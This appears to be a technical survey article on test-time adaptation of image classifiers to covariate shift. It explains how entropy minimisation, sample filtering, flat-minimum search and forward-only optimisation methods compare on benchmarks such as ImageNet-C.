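# Test-time adaptation to distribution shift: methods with and without backpropagation

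## What test-time adaptation is and where backpropagation enters

Test-time adaptation (TTA) is a family of machine-learning techniques that adjust a trained model during use, based only on the unlabelled inputs it receives. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes. Developers normally freeze the network after training, but the images it receives in use often differ from its training images, which can greatly reduce its accuracy. TTA therefore allows some part of the network to change during use.

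ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, reaches 76.1% accuracy on clean photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. ImageNet-C is a copy of the ImageNet validation images degraded by effects such as noise, blur and fog. In *Tempora*, a study of adaptation under time limits, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) measured an average accuracy of 18.2% for the same architecture on ImageNet-C at the highest of five severity levels. The network still gets 59.1% right when only the brightness changes, but 5.4% when the contrast changes and 2.6% under impulse noise, the coloured version of salt-and-pepper speckle.

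### Covariate shift

Let x be an image and y its class label. The source domain is the distribution of images and labels on which the developers trained the model, and the target domain is the distribution it encounters in use. Under covariate shift, p(x) differs between the two domains, but the relation between image and label, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, fog changes how a car looks in an image, but the correct label is still "car".

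The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes covariate shift from three other kinds of shift. In concept shift, the images look the same but their meaning changes. For example, road-surface features that meant "safe" in dry weather mean "unsafe" in the wet. In label shift, the class proportions change, as when a diagnostic model trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients is used in a region where the disease is common. In conditional shift, the make-up of a class changes, for example from mostly sedans to mostly trucks under the label "car". Entirely new classes are a further problem.

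The survey covers only covariate shift, as does most of the field. This restriction makes sense because unlabelled images carry plenty of information about p(x) but, on their own, none about a changed p(y|x). A method that uses only images could not detect, for example, that wet roads have become dangerous.

### What separates TTA from its neighbours

Domain adaptation, an older approach, trains a model on labelled source images and unlabelled target images, then freezes it. Domain generalisation trains a model on several source domains, in the hope that it will cope with an unseen one, and also freezes it. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao, 2024), a survey of more than 400 papers, presents test-time adaptation (TTA) as a combination of the two, in which the model trains only on source data and adapts to the target during inference.

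Test-time training is closer to test-time adaptation. It also updates the model on incoming test images, but it first changes the original training by adding a second task that needs no labels, such as predicting the angle by which an image has been rotated. The model then continues training on that task with the test images. *TENT* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the most widely copied TTA method, distinguishes these approaches by their losses. Domain adaptation minimises a loss over source and target data. Test-time training minimises a joint loss on source data, then the label-free part of that loss on target data. What *TENT* calls "fully test-time adaptation" minimises a loss on the target images only, so it can start from any suitable trained model, including one trained by someone else on data that is no longer available.

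Giving up the source data can reduce accuracy, as an example in the same paper shows. Without adaptation, a model trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) got 71.3% of house numbers photographed from the street (SVHN) wrong. A domain-adaptation method with access to both datasets lowered the error to 38.7%, while Tent, the paper's own method, raised it to 79.8%.

The "no source data" rule is also applied loosely. Many methods need source statistics, which are the means and standard deviations of the model's activations on clean source images. Niu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes*, found that 32 unlabelled images were enough to estimate these statistics for ImageNet. Such methods still count as TTA because they don't retrain the model on labelled data, but someone needs access to source images to compute the statistics.

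### The forward pass and the normalisation layers

In a forward pass the network turns an image into a prediction, layer by layer. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous one produced, its activations, and computes new ones. Nearly everything in TTA turns on one type of layer in this chain, the normalisation layer, which does two things in sequence:

x̂ = (x − μ) / σ

x′ = γ·x̂ + β

The first line standardises an activation x using a mean μ and a standard deviation σ (implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). The second applies a scale γ and a shift β, called the affine parameters, which the network learned in training. Affine parameters are few, making up less than 1% of all parameters in the models that Wang and colleagues adapted with Tent.

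Batch normalisation and layer normalisation share these two lines but differ in where μ and σ come from. During training, batch normalisation computes one pair for each channel (each feature detector) across all images in a batch and all positions in each image, and keeps a running average. In ordinary use, it applies that stored average to every input. Fog changes the mean and spread of the activations, but the layer still subtracts the old mean and divides by the old spread, so the next layer receives numbers that are off-centre and wrongly scaled. Layer normalisation computes μ and σ from the features of each input separately, so it has no stored statistics that could become outdated.

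The two main test models in this literature are ResNet-50, which in its standard form uses batch normalisation, and the vision transformer (ViT), which uses layer normalisation. A ViT cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a vector, adds one extra vector called the classification token, and passes them all through a stack of transformer layers. A final layer, the head, predicts the class from the classification token. ViT-Base, the common size, has roughly 38,000 affine parameters in its normalisation layers (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *ZOTTA*). Some papers also test a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which computes its statistics from groups of channels within one image so, like layer normalisation, it has no stored statistics to correct.

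The available adaptation methods depend on the model's architecture. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) tested the simplest method, which replaces stored batch statistics with those of the current test batch. On a convolutional network with batch normalisation throughout, it cut the average error on corrupted images from 43.5% to 20.4%. On a transformer that labels street scenes pixel by pixel and has only one batch normalisation layer, it reduced the overlap between predicted and true regions from 56.7% to 52.0%. The transformer received one image at a time, which gives poor batch statistics whatever the architecture, so the architecture may not be the only cause of the drop.

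### Softmax, entropy and the lack of labels

The last layer produces one raw score zᵢ per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Training compares these probabilities with the true label. During use there is no label, so an adaptation method that wants something to minimise has to make do with the prediction itself. The usual choice is prediction entropy:

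H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. With three classes, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give an entropy of about 1.03 (using natural logarithms), and probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give about 0.39.

Lower entropy does not necessarily mean better predictions, because entropy is calculated without the right answer and a confident mistake can have entropy as low as a confident correct prediction. The case for minimising entropy is empirical. On corrupted versions of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Wang and colleagues showed in the Tent paper that low-entropy predictions are more often correct, and that stronger corruption raises both entropy and the true loss. They also pointed out that minimising the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, in which the model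 puts all probability on whatever class already leads. They therefore optimise over a batch of images that share the same parameters. This makes a trivial solution harder to reach but still possible, since a model that assigns every image to one class with full confidence also has zero entropy.

### The backward pass and its demands

Given a loss L, gradient descent changes the parameters θ by a small step in the direction that reduces it:

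θ(new) = θ − α·∇L(θ)

Here α is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute the gradient. It applies the chain rule at each layer, working from the loss back towards the input. This second pass through the network is called the backward pass, and a TTA method that includes one is backpropagation-based.

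The trip back uses numbers from the trip out. Take the scale γ in a normalisation layer. Since x′ = γ·x̂ + β, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂γ = Σ (∂L/∂x′)·x̂

summed over every position and image that shares this γ. The factor ∂L/∂x′ arrives from the layers above. The factor x̂ dates from the forward pass, so the program must have kept it. The same goes for the inputs of normalisation steps and non-linear functions further up, because the derivative there depends on the value that went in. A forward pass alone can discard each layer's activations as soon as later layers no longer need them. A forward pass that prepares for a backward pass has to hold on to activations all the way from the loss down to the lowest parameter it intends to update.

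Updating only the affine parameters therefore saves less memory than their small share of the total (under 1%) would suggest, because normalisation layers sit at every depth of the network. For ViT-Base, Niu and colleagues report memory use of about 5.2 GB for Tent and 0.8 GB for their own method, which has no backward pass.

Backpropagation has two more requirements that some hardware cannot meet. First, the model must be differentiable. Deployed models are often quantised, with their numbers rounded to 8 bits or fewer, and the gradient of a rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so no useful gradient passes back through it. Second, most gradient-based methods update the model's weights, which is impossible on some specialised chips because the parameters are hard-coded.

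### The benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruption algorithms to the ImageNet validation images at five severities, which makes 75 damaged copies. The corruptions fall into four groups:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
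| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Where possible, the corruption algorithms vary from image to image, so no two images have the same fog pattern. CIFAR-10-C applies the same idea to CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and has 10,000 test images per corruption.

Hendrycks and Dietterich meant ImageNet-C to test a finished network, and discouraged training on its corruptions. TTA does learn from them, though without labels and during the test. An ImageNet-C score after adaptation therefore measures how well a method adjusts to corruptions as it encounters them, not how well a fixed network withstands corruptions it has never seen.

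Papers report ImageNet-C results at different severity levels, so comparisons between them are easy to misread. The Tent paper's main error figure, 44.0%, is an average over all five levels. Sreeram and colleagues ran Tent at level 5 only and got an error of 57.1% (42.9% accuracy). Both used a ResNet-50. Most later papers report results at level 5.

Artificial corruptions are one of many kinds of covariate shift. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary photographs of those classes and 63.9% of the renditions. The study also found that results on ImageNet-C's synthetic blur tracked results on 1,000 real blurry photographs, which is some reason to trust that benchmark. But training techniques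 that helped with changes of texture did little when shopfront photographs came from a different country. The study tested no adaptation methods, but a ranking of them on noise and blur is probably a poor guide to how they would handle a move from Mexico to France.

### Reset and continual protocols

Most TTA experiments run online. Batches arrive one after another, the method processes each batch once, and its predictions are scored as it makes them. Protocols differ in how they handle a change in the corruption.

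Under the reset protocol, the experimenter restores the source model before each new corruption. Sreeram and colleagues do this, using 781 batches of 64 images per corruption, which covers nearly all 50,000 validation images. Under the continual protocol, which Wang, Fink and colleagues introduced with their method CoTTA, the model adapts to one corruption after another without a reset. Continual runs on ImageNet-C normally use 5,000 images per corruption, as Maharana and colleagues note, so one pass through all fifteen corruptions uses 75,000. Some experimenters repeat the pass ten times, and others blend each corruption gradually into the next.

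The choice of protocol can change whether a method appears to help. In the CoTTA paper, Tent's average error on CIFAR-10-C was 18.6% with resets and 20.7% without. Recomputing the batch statistics without any learning gave 20.4%, so Tent's gradient steps reduced error by 1.8 percentage points with resets and increased it by 0.3 without them. Resetting also requires the system to be told when the corruption has changed, and Wang and colleagues mark Tent's better figure as relying on that extra information. But the continual protocol, at least on ImageNet-C, gives a method a tenth as many images to learn each corruption from, and neither protocol is simply a harder version of the other.

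### Three kinds of method

Researchers have not agreed on how to classify TTA methods. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) sorts them by the form in which test data arrive, while Maharana and colleagues sort them by what a method changes and how. To understand what backpropagation contributes, we need to know whether a method minimises a loss over some set of parameters and whether it runs a backward pass to do so.

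| Kind | Minimises a loss over parameters? | Backward pass? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation-based | yes | yes | Tent, CoTTA |
| Optimisation-free | no | no | batch-statistics correction, T3A, LAME |
| Forward-only optimisation | yes | no | FOA, PACE, ZOTTA |

Optimisation-free methods apply a fixed rule, which may recompute batch statistics, adjust the final classifier (T3A) or correct the output probabilities (LAME). LAME does solve a small optimisation problem, but over the outputs for the current batch, without changing the model's parameters.

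Forward-only optimisation tries candidate parameters, scores each one with a forward pass, and moves towards those that score well. In FOA, by Niu and colleagues, the candidates are a few extra input vectors, called a prompt, placed before the first layer of a ViT. *Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Cygert and Masana, 2026) presents PACE, which searches over the affine parameters instead.

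The literature often calls both kinds "gradient-free" or "BP-free", which obscures the difference between them. Niu and colleagues use "gradient-free" for methods that correct statistics, outputs or classifiers, and set their own FOA apart. Sreeram and colleagues list three gradient-free methods, none of which optimises anything. A results table in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) lists T3A, LAME and FOA under "BP-free", though only FOA minimises a loss by adjusting what it feeds the model. Zhang and colleagues divide backpropagation-free methods into "learning-free" and "learning-based", which does separate the two kinds.

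The title of the ZOTTA paper calls the method "gradient-free", which is confusing because ZOTTA is a zeroth-order method that estimates a gradient. It perturbs the parameters in a random direction and then in the opposite one, compares the two losses, and builds the estimate from many such comparisons. It then uses the estimate to take an ordinary descent step. ZOTTA belongs with forward-only optimisation because it does not use a backward pass.

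Some methods combine optimisation-free and gradient-based adaptation. Tent first recomputes the batch statistics during the forward pass, which requires no optimisation, and then updates γ and β using gradients. In Tempora's results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, accuracy is 18.2% without adaptation, 31.7% with recomputed statistics and 42.9% with Tent. These figures suggest that more than half of Tent's gain of almost 25 points is available without a backward pass. A ViT has no batch statistics to recompute, so a comparison on one architecture may not carry over to the other.

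### The usual claim

Papers in this field tend to say that backpropagation lets a model learn more from the test stream but risks teaching it the wrong things, and that methods without it are safer but weaker. Niu and colleagues write that gradient-free methods reduce the risk of forgetting the source domain because they leave the original weights alone, but have limited capacity to learn because they do not use the model's responses to test images to optimise anything. Sójka and colleagues similarly describe T3A, LAME and batch-statistics methods as having limited capacity. Wang, Fink and colleagues describe two risks of backpropagation: a model that trains on its own predictions reinforces its early mistakes, and long adaptation erodes what it learned from the source data.

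The reasoning is plausible for the methods it was built on, but it assumes that a method without a backward pass also has no loss to minimise and leaves the weights unchanged. This is true of T3A and LAME but not of forward-only optimisation. FOA, PACE and ZOTTA all minimise a loss without a backward pass, and all but FOA also change the weights.

PACE and ZOTTA optimise an unsupervised objective without backpropagation. If optimising such an objective is what makes adaptation risky, they should carry the same risk, and removing backpropagation does not by itself make adaptation safer. They have no obvious reason to share the weakness of T3A and LAME if that weakness comes from not optimising anything. The backward pass itself adds less than the usual claim implies. It gives an exact gradient for tens of thousands of parameters at once, whereas a forward pass gives only the loss, a single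 number.

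## Methods that update weights by backpropagation

Most later backpropagation-based methods build on Tent and its entropy loss. This loss does not use the true label, so even its exact gradient carries no information about which class is correct. These later methods try to limit the harm this can cause by leaving out some images, comparing several predictions, or changing the optimiser or the network.

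### Tent step by step

Before the first test image arrives, Tent discards the stored batch-normalisation statistics and hands the affine parameters γ and β of every normalisation layer to the optimiser. All other weights stay frozen. For each batch, the procedure that Wang and colleagues describe in the Tent paper then runs as follows:

1. The forward pass computes μ and σ for each normalisation layer from the current batch, one layer after another, and produces class probabilities for every image.
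2. The most probable class becomes the prediction for each image.
3. Tent computes the entropy of each prediction and averages it over the batch.
4. The backward pass computes the gradient of this average with respect to γ and β.
5. The optimiser takes one small step against the gradient, and the next batch arrives.

Because the predictions come before the update, a gradient step only helps later batches. A second forward pass after the update would let the current batch benefit too, but Wang and colleagues leave it out by default to save time. On ImageNet they use batches of 64 images and a learning rate of 0.00025. (The paper's diagram of the update has a plus sign in front of the gradient, which would increase entropy. The method subtracts it.)

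Tent had an error of 44.0% on ImageNet-C, averaged over all severities, compared with 49.9% for recomputed statistics alone. On CIFAR-100-C at severity 5, the error was 67.2% without adaptation, 42.6% with recomputed statistics and 37.3% with Tent, this time with predictions made after adaptation had finished. Recomputing the statistics moved the network's internal features closer to those of clean images, while Tent's gradient steps moved them further away, towards the features of a comparison model that Wang and colleagues had adapted with the true labels.

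Tent updates only a small set of parameters, partly to protect what the model learned from the source data, because the method has no record of that data except the weights. Wang and colleagues found that updating all the weights never improved on the unadapted model, and that updating only the last layer improved results at first but then made them worse. But the best choice of parameters depends on the shift. On VisDA-C, where a model trained on rendered 3D objects has to recognise real ones, Tent reduced the error from 56.1% to 45.6%, and updating every layer except the final classifier reduced it to 39.6%.

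A single Tent step achieves very little. In *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran Tent on a ResNet-50 at severity 5 and restored the source model after every batch. Accuracy averaged 30.6% over the fifteen corruptions, below the 33.5% they got from recomputed statistics. When they kept Tent's updates across all the batches of a corruption, accuracy reached 42.6%. The gain therefore accumulates over hundreds of small steps, and errors can accumulate in the same way.

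### The gradient of entropy

To see what a step does, take the derivative of the entropy with respect to one raw class score, or logit, zₖ. The derivative of the softmax is ∂pᵢ/∂zₖ = pᵢ(δᵢₖ − pₖ), where δᵢₖ is 1 if i = k and 0 otherwise. Applying the chain rule to H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ gives

∂H/∂zₖ = −Σᵢ (log pᵢ + 1)·pᵢ(δᵢₖ − pₖ)

= −pₖ(log pₖ + 1) + pₖ Σᵢ pᵢ(log pᵢ + 1)

The probabilities sum to 1, and Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ is −H, so the last sum equals 1 − H. The ones cancel, which leaves

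∂H/∂zₖ = −pₖ(log pₖ + H)

Suppose two classes have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The entropy is about 0.611. Its gradient with respect to the logits is −0.7 × (−0.357 + 0.611) ≈ −0.18 for the leading class and −0.3 × (−1.204 + 0.611) ≈ +0.18 for the other. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the leading class's logit and lowers the other. A step of size 1 applied directly to the logits would raise the leading class's probability from 0.7 to about 0.77.

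In ordinary training, by contrast, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is pₖ − yₖ, where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. If the leading class is correct, the two gradients are −0.3 and +0.3, which have the same signs as the entropy gradients. If the other class is correct, they become +0.7 and −0.7, which have the opposite signs, while the entropy gradients stay the same.

This holds for any number of classes. The average of log pᵢ, weighted by the probabilities, is −H, and the largest log pᵢ can't be below that average. The gradient for the leading class is therefore negative, or zero if all classes are equally likely. *ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem: minimising entropy pushes up the largest logit regardless of the true label.

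Images on which the model is fairly confident but not certain contribute most to the gradient, at least at the level of the logits. With two classes, the gradient's magnitude is p(1 − p)·log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the leading class. It is zero at p = 0.5, peaks at about 0.22 near p = 0.82, and falls to 0.05 at p = 0.99.

A network can reduce entropy without improving any prediction by making all its logits larger. Doubling them turns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 into about 0.84 and 0.16, which reduces the entropy from 0.61 to 0.43 and changes no decision. The network can also shift its predictions for all images towards one class, which ends in collapse. Chen and colleagues tracked both effects in a ResNet-50 with group normalisation on images with snow. Under Tent, the logits grew quickly and the predictions drifted towards a dominant class.

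Tent can improve accuracy even when most initial predictions are wrong. In the 2022 study by Niu and colleagues, a ResNet-50 with recomputed statistics had an accuracy of 15.5% under Gaussian noise at severity 5, and Tent raised it to 28.4%. The derivation above describes one image's logits, but Tent changes γ and β, which all images share, so each image's logits move according to the combined gradients of the whole batch. A plausible explanation for the improvement is that wrong predictions are spread over many classes, so their effects partly cancel, while correct ones reinforce each other. The link between entropy and correctness is loose, though. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.22 between the change in entropy and the change in true loss on CIFAR-100-C.

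### Choosing which images to learn from

The 2022 study by Niu and colleagues began with a simple test. They sorted test images by entropy, adapted a ResNet-50 on only part of them, and measured accuracy on all of them. Low-entropy images helped most, and adding images with very high entropy made the result worse. Their method, ETA, therefore skips any image whose entropy E exceeds a threshold E₀ and gives the others the weight

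exp(E₀ − E)

The threshold is 0.4 times the largest possible entropy, or about 2.76 for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. An image just below the threshold has a weight of 1, an image with an entropy of 1 has a weight of almost 6, and a completely certain prediction would have a weight of about 16. The weighting partly makes up for the small gradients that near-certain predictions produce.

ETA also skips redundant images. It keeps a running average of the predicted probabilities for the images it has used, and measures the cosine similarity between each new prediction and that average. On ImageNet, it uses an image only if the similarity is below 0.05. Niu and colleagues introduced this filter mainly to save backward passes. It should also slow a drift towards one class, because predictions of a class that already dominates the average will resemble the average, and ETA will skip those images.

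Their ablation on Gaussian noise at severity 5 separates the two filters:

| ResNet-50, Gaussian noise | Accuracy | Images in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 28.4% | 50,000 |
| With entropy filter and weights | 34.3% | 26,694 |
| With redundancy filter as well | 35.0% | 19,121 |

Almost all the improvement in accuracy comes from the entropy filter and the weights. The redundancy filter mostly saves computation.

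Averaged over all fifteen corruptions at severity 5, with the model reset before each, ETA reached 48.1% accuracy and Tent 42.6%. The gain was much smaller on CIFAR-10-C, where the error averaged over all severities fell from 20.2% to 19.4%. The full method, EATA, adds a penalty on changes to weights that matter for clean images.

The filter's effectiveness depends on its threshold, E₀. In the ablation, accuracy was highest when E₀ was between 0.4 and 0.5 times the maximum. A lower threshold left too few samples to learn from, and a higher one let in samples that produced harmful gradients. The filter also can't remove samples that the model gets wrong with high confidence, because it selects samples only by the model's confidence.

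DeYO (2024) adds a second test to the check on the model's confidence. It cuts the image into patches, shuffles them, and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. Shuffling destroys the object's shape, so the probability should fall sharply if the prediction depends on shape. If it hardly changes, the model was probably relying on background or texture, and DeYO leaves the image out of the update even when the prediction's entropy is low.

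### SAR and flat minima

In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe a failure of entropy minimisation. They adapted a ResNet-50 with group normalisation to images with Gaussian noise. At severity 3, the length of the gradient over all trainable parameters stayed in a stable range. At severity 5, it jumped and then dropped to almost zero, and the model assigned nearly every image to the same class. The final drop fits the formula above, since predictions made with complete certainty produce no entropy gradient, which leaves a collapsed model with no gradient to help it recover.

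SAR, the method proposed in the 2023 paper, filters images by entropy, much as ETA does, to remove those with large gradients. It uses entropy because entropy always lies between zero and the logarithm of the number of classes, whereas the typical size of a gradient varies with the model and the corruption, so no single gradient threshold would work. The filter removes some images with large gradients but leaves those with low entropy.

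SAR deals with the remaining images by looking for a flat minimum, a region where small changes to the parameters hardly change the loss. A single bad update does less damage there. Each update has two steps:

ε = ρ·g / ‖g‖, where g = ∇E(θ)

θ(new) = θ − α·∇E(θ + ε)

SAR first computes the gradient at the current parameters θ and moves a short distance ρ in the direction in which entropy rises fastest. It computes a second gradient there, then returns to θ and updates the parameters with that second gradient. This makes the update larger along directions in which the entropy curves sharply. For example, if a single parameter has a slope of 1 and ρ is 0.05, the second gradient is 1.1 when the slope increases by 2 per unit and 3 when it increases by 40 per unit.

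To a first approximation, the entropy at the uphill point is E(θ) + ρ‖g‖, so minimising it amounts to minimising the entropy plus a penalty on the length of the gradient, which jumped before the collapse. As a last resort, SAR restores the source values of γ and β when a running average of the entropy falls below a small threshold.

Results from a later paper suggest that SAR's advantage over Tent comes from preventing severe failures rather than from adapting better in general. *Learning to Generate Gradients for Test-Time Adaptation via Test-Time Training Layers* (Deng, Niu and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods with a ViT-Base on ImageNet-C at severity 5. Average accuracy was 55.5% without adaptation, 59.6% with Tent and 62.7% with SAR. SAR's average was higher than Tent's because of fog, where SAR scored 69.1% and Tent 2.3%. Over the other fourteen corruptions, Tent averaged 63.7%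 and SAR 62.2%, although SAR was more than 11 points better on snow and more than 21 points worse on reduced contrast.

### MEMO and SHOT-IM: the entropy of an average

Tent averages the entropies of several predictions. MEMO and SHOT-IM use the entropy of an average prediction, for opposite purposes.

MEMO (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) adapts the model to one image at a time. It makes many altered copies of the image using AugMix, which mixes simple image operations and excludes those that resemble the benchmark's corruptions. It averages the model's predicted probabilities across the copies, then takes one gradient step on all the model's parameters to reduce the entropy of that average. The updated model classifies the original image, and MEMO restores the source model before the next one.

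Suppose the model gives one altered copy of an input probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another copy 0.1 and 0.9. Each prediction has an entropy of about 0.33, but their average, 0.5 and 0.5, has an entropy of 0.69. MEMO's loss is the entropy of the average, so it is high when predictions are confident but disagree. To make it low, the model has to assign the same class to every copy. Unlike Tent, MEMO therefore uses the fact that the alterations should not change the label. However, the loss can be just as low when the model assigns every copy the same wrong class.

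Zhang and colleagues report that MEMO improves accuracy by 1 to 8 percentage points over unadapted models on their benchmarks. In a 2022 comparison by Niu and colleagues, which used a ResNet-50 at severity 5 and 64 copies per image, MEMO raised accuracy from 18.0% to 23.9%. Averaging the predictions for the copies without any update gave 17.7%, so averaging alone does not explain the improvement. Some of it may come from the normalisation layers, because MEMO by default also mixes a little of the test image's statistics into the stored ones. ETA reached 48.1% in the same comparison, but it learns from thousands of images, while MEMO resets its weights after each one. Because of this reset, a bad update affects only one prediction, so MEMO can safely update all the weights.

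SHOT-IM comes from SHOT, a 2020 method for adapting a model offline, over several passes through the target data, without access to the source data. IM stands for information maximisation. For a batch of B images with predictions p₁, …, p_B and an average prediction p̄, the loss is

L = (1/B) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) − H(p̄)

The first term is Tent's loss. The second has a minus sign, so the loss falls when the average prediction is spread over many classes, and collapse to a single class no longer minimises it. For example, with two images and two classes, if the model assigns both images to the same class with certainty, both terms are zero and so is the loss. If it assigns them to different classes with certainty, the first term is still zero, but the average prediction is 0.5 for each class and the loss falls to −0.69.

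MEMO reduces the entropy of its average prediction because the predictions are all for one image and should agree. SHOT-IM's second loss term increases this entropy because its predictions are for different images, which should vary if the stream contains a mix of classes. If a camera sees mostly cars for an hour, this term penalizes correct predictions.

### Learning from a degraded copy: SPA

ETA, SAR and MEMO date from 2021 to 2023, and newer papers use them mainly as baselines. *Self-Bootstrapping for Versatile Test-Time Adaptation* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes SPA, which makes a degraded copy of each test image and trains the model to make the same prediction for the copy as for the original, instead of using entropy. The prediction for the original is a fixed target, so no gradient flows back through it. SPA uses an image only if the model is more confident about the original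 than about the copy.

If q is the target and p is the prediction for the copy, the usual form of this loss has the gradient pₖ − qₖ for class k. With a target of 0.7 and 0.3 and a prediction of 0.6 and 0.4, the gradients are −0.1 and +0.1. They reach zero once the prediction matches the target, whereas minimizing entropy keeps pushing the prediction toward certainty. If the target is wrong, the model still learns the wrong class.

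To degrade an image, Niu and colleagues decompose it into spatial frequencies, where low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies carry fine detail. They randomly delete some of the low-frequency strengths, then add Gaussian noise to supply a training signal at high frequencies. With a ViT-Base on ImageNet-C at severity 5, SPA raised accuracy from 55.5% to 70.1%. It reached 65.6% without the low-frequency deletion and 67.7% without the noise. Accuracy fell to 4.9% when gradients could also flow through the target, so holding the target fixed is essential.

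Adding Gaussian noise is questionable on a benchmark that includes Gaussian noise among its corruptions, and MEMO avoided such overlap. But SPA also improved accuracy on other corruptions, from 62.2% to 74.1% on snow and from 46.0% to 74.0% on elastic distortion. On ImageNet-R, it raised accuracy from 59.5% to 68.2%, slightly below DeYO's 68.7%.

### Changing the optimiser: MGTTA and CMF

Deng and colleagues propose MGTTA, which keeps the backward pass but replaces the optimiser with a small neural network. They reason that a single batch gives a noisy gradient while the useful direction changes slowly, so an optimiser with a memory of past gradients should be able to separate that direction from the noise.

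For each affine parameter, the learned optimiser keeps a tiny linear layer as its memory. When a new gradient arrives, the optimiser briefly trains this layer to reconstruct the gradient, which stores information about it in the layer's weights. It then passes the gradient through the updated layer and a few other operations, and uses the output in place of the raw gradient. The last operation limits the output to between −1 and 1, so no single gradient can cause an arbitrarily large step.

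MGTTA's optimiser needs training before use, which Deng and colleagues do without labels on 128 images set aside from ImageNet-C. With a ViT-Base at severity 5, MGTTA then reaches 71.3% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for Tent. After adapting on only 35 of the 782 batches, MGTTA already averages 69.3%, while Tent averages 55.4%, marginally below the unadapted model.

Not all of this is due to the optimiser. MGTTA also uses a richer loss, which adds a penalty for activations that depart from source statistics. Deng and colleagues tested the loss with an ordinary optimiser on three other datasets:

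| ViT-Base accuracy | Tent | MGTTA's loss, ordinary optimiser | Full MGTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 63.9% | 67.2% | 70.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 49.1% | 51.9% | 53.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 52.9% | 55.1% | 56.7% |

ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that models often misclassify. On all three datasets, the loss accounts for at least half of the gain over Tent. MGTTA also has an advantage on ImageNet-C, because its optimiser has already processed examples of the benchmark's corruptions. The results on the other datasets show that MGTTA doesn't depend entirely on this advantage.

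CMF (continual momentum filtering, 2024) also smooths the parameters after the gradient step, using a Kalman filter, a standard technique for tracking a changing quantity through noisy readings. The filter treats the newly updated parameters as a noisy measurement and combines them with a running estimate that stays tied to the source model. MGTTA instead corrects the gradients before they are applied to the parameters.

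The papers on SPA and MGTTA both test a ViT-Base on ImageNet-C at severity 5, and most of their shared baselines agree to the decimal:

| Method | Deng and colleagues | Niu and colleagues (SPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Tent | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| SAR | 62.7% | 62.7% |
| EATA | 66.5% | 67.8% |
| DeYO | 68.2% | 66.0% |
| SPA | – | 70.1% |
| MGTTA | 71.3% | – |

Both papers seem to have reset the model between corruptions. Tent scores 2.3% on fog but 79.1% on brightness, the next corruption in the usual order, and a collapsed model would be unlikely to recover without a reset. EATA and DeYO rank in opposite order in the two papers, probably because the settings differ. If a baseline's score can differ by 2 points between papers, the 1.2-point gap between SPA and MGTTA is weak evidence of which is better.

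### Changing the network: ZeroSIAM

Filters and learned optimisers leave Tent's basic weakness in place, since a model that gives every image the same certain answer still has the lowest possible entropy. Chen and colleagues try to block that route with a change to the network. Their method, ZeroSIAM, inserts one extra linear layer, the predictor, between the body of the network and its final classifier. Each image then yields two predictions from a single pass through the body. The prediction pᵒ goes through the extra layer, and pʳ bypasses it. The loss is

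L = H(pᵒ) + D(pᵒ, pʳ)

where D measures how far apart the two predictions are, and pʳ counts as a fixed target. The extra layer starts out as an identity function, so at first the two predictions are the same and only the entropy term has any effect. Gradient descent then updates the extra layer together with γ and β. The model's actual answer is always pʳ.

Chen and colleagues argue that shortcuts such as enlarging all logits are so simple that a single linear layer can learn them. The extra layer therefore learns them quickly, which moves pᵒ away from pʳ, and D then penalises the difference. They also give a proof, under certain assumptions, that the entropy stays above a positive minimum. However, the loss itself doesn't exclude collapse, because both terms are zero if both predictions put all probability on the same class for every image. The protection has to come from the path that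 training takes, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

In one experiment with a ViT-Base and images arriving in class order, Tent reached 47.3% and ZeroSIAM 64.1%. ZeroSIAM still reached 60.7% with a fixed, slightly random layer in place of the learned one. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having two different routes to the classifier rather than from what the layer learns.

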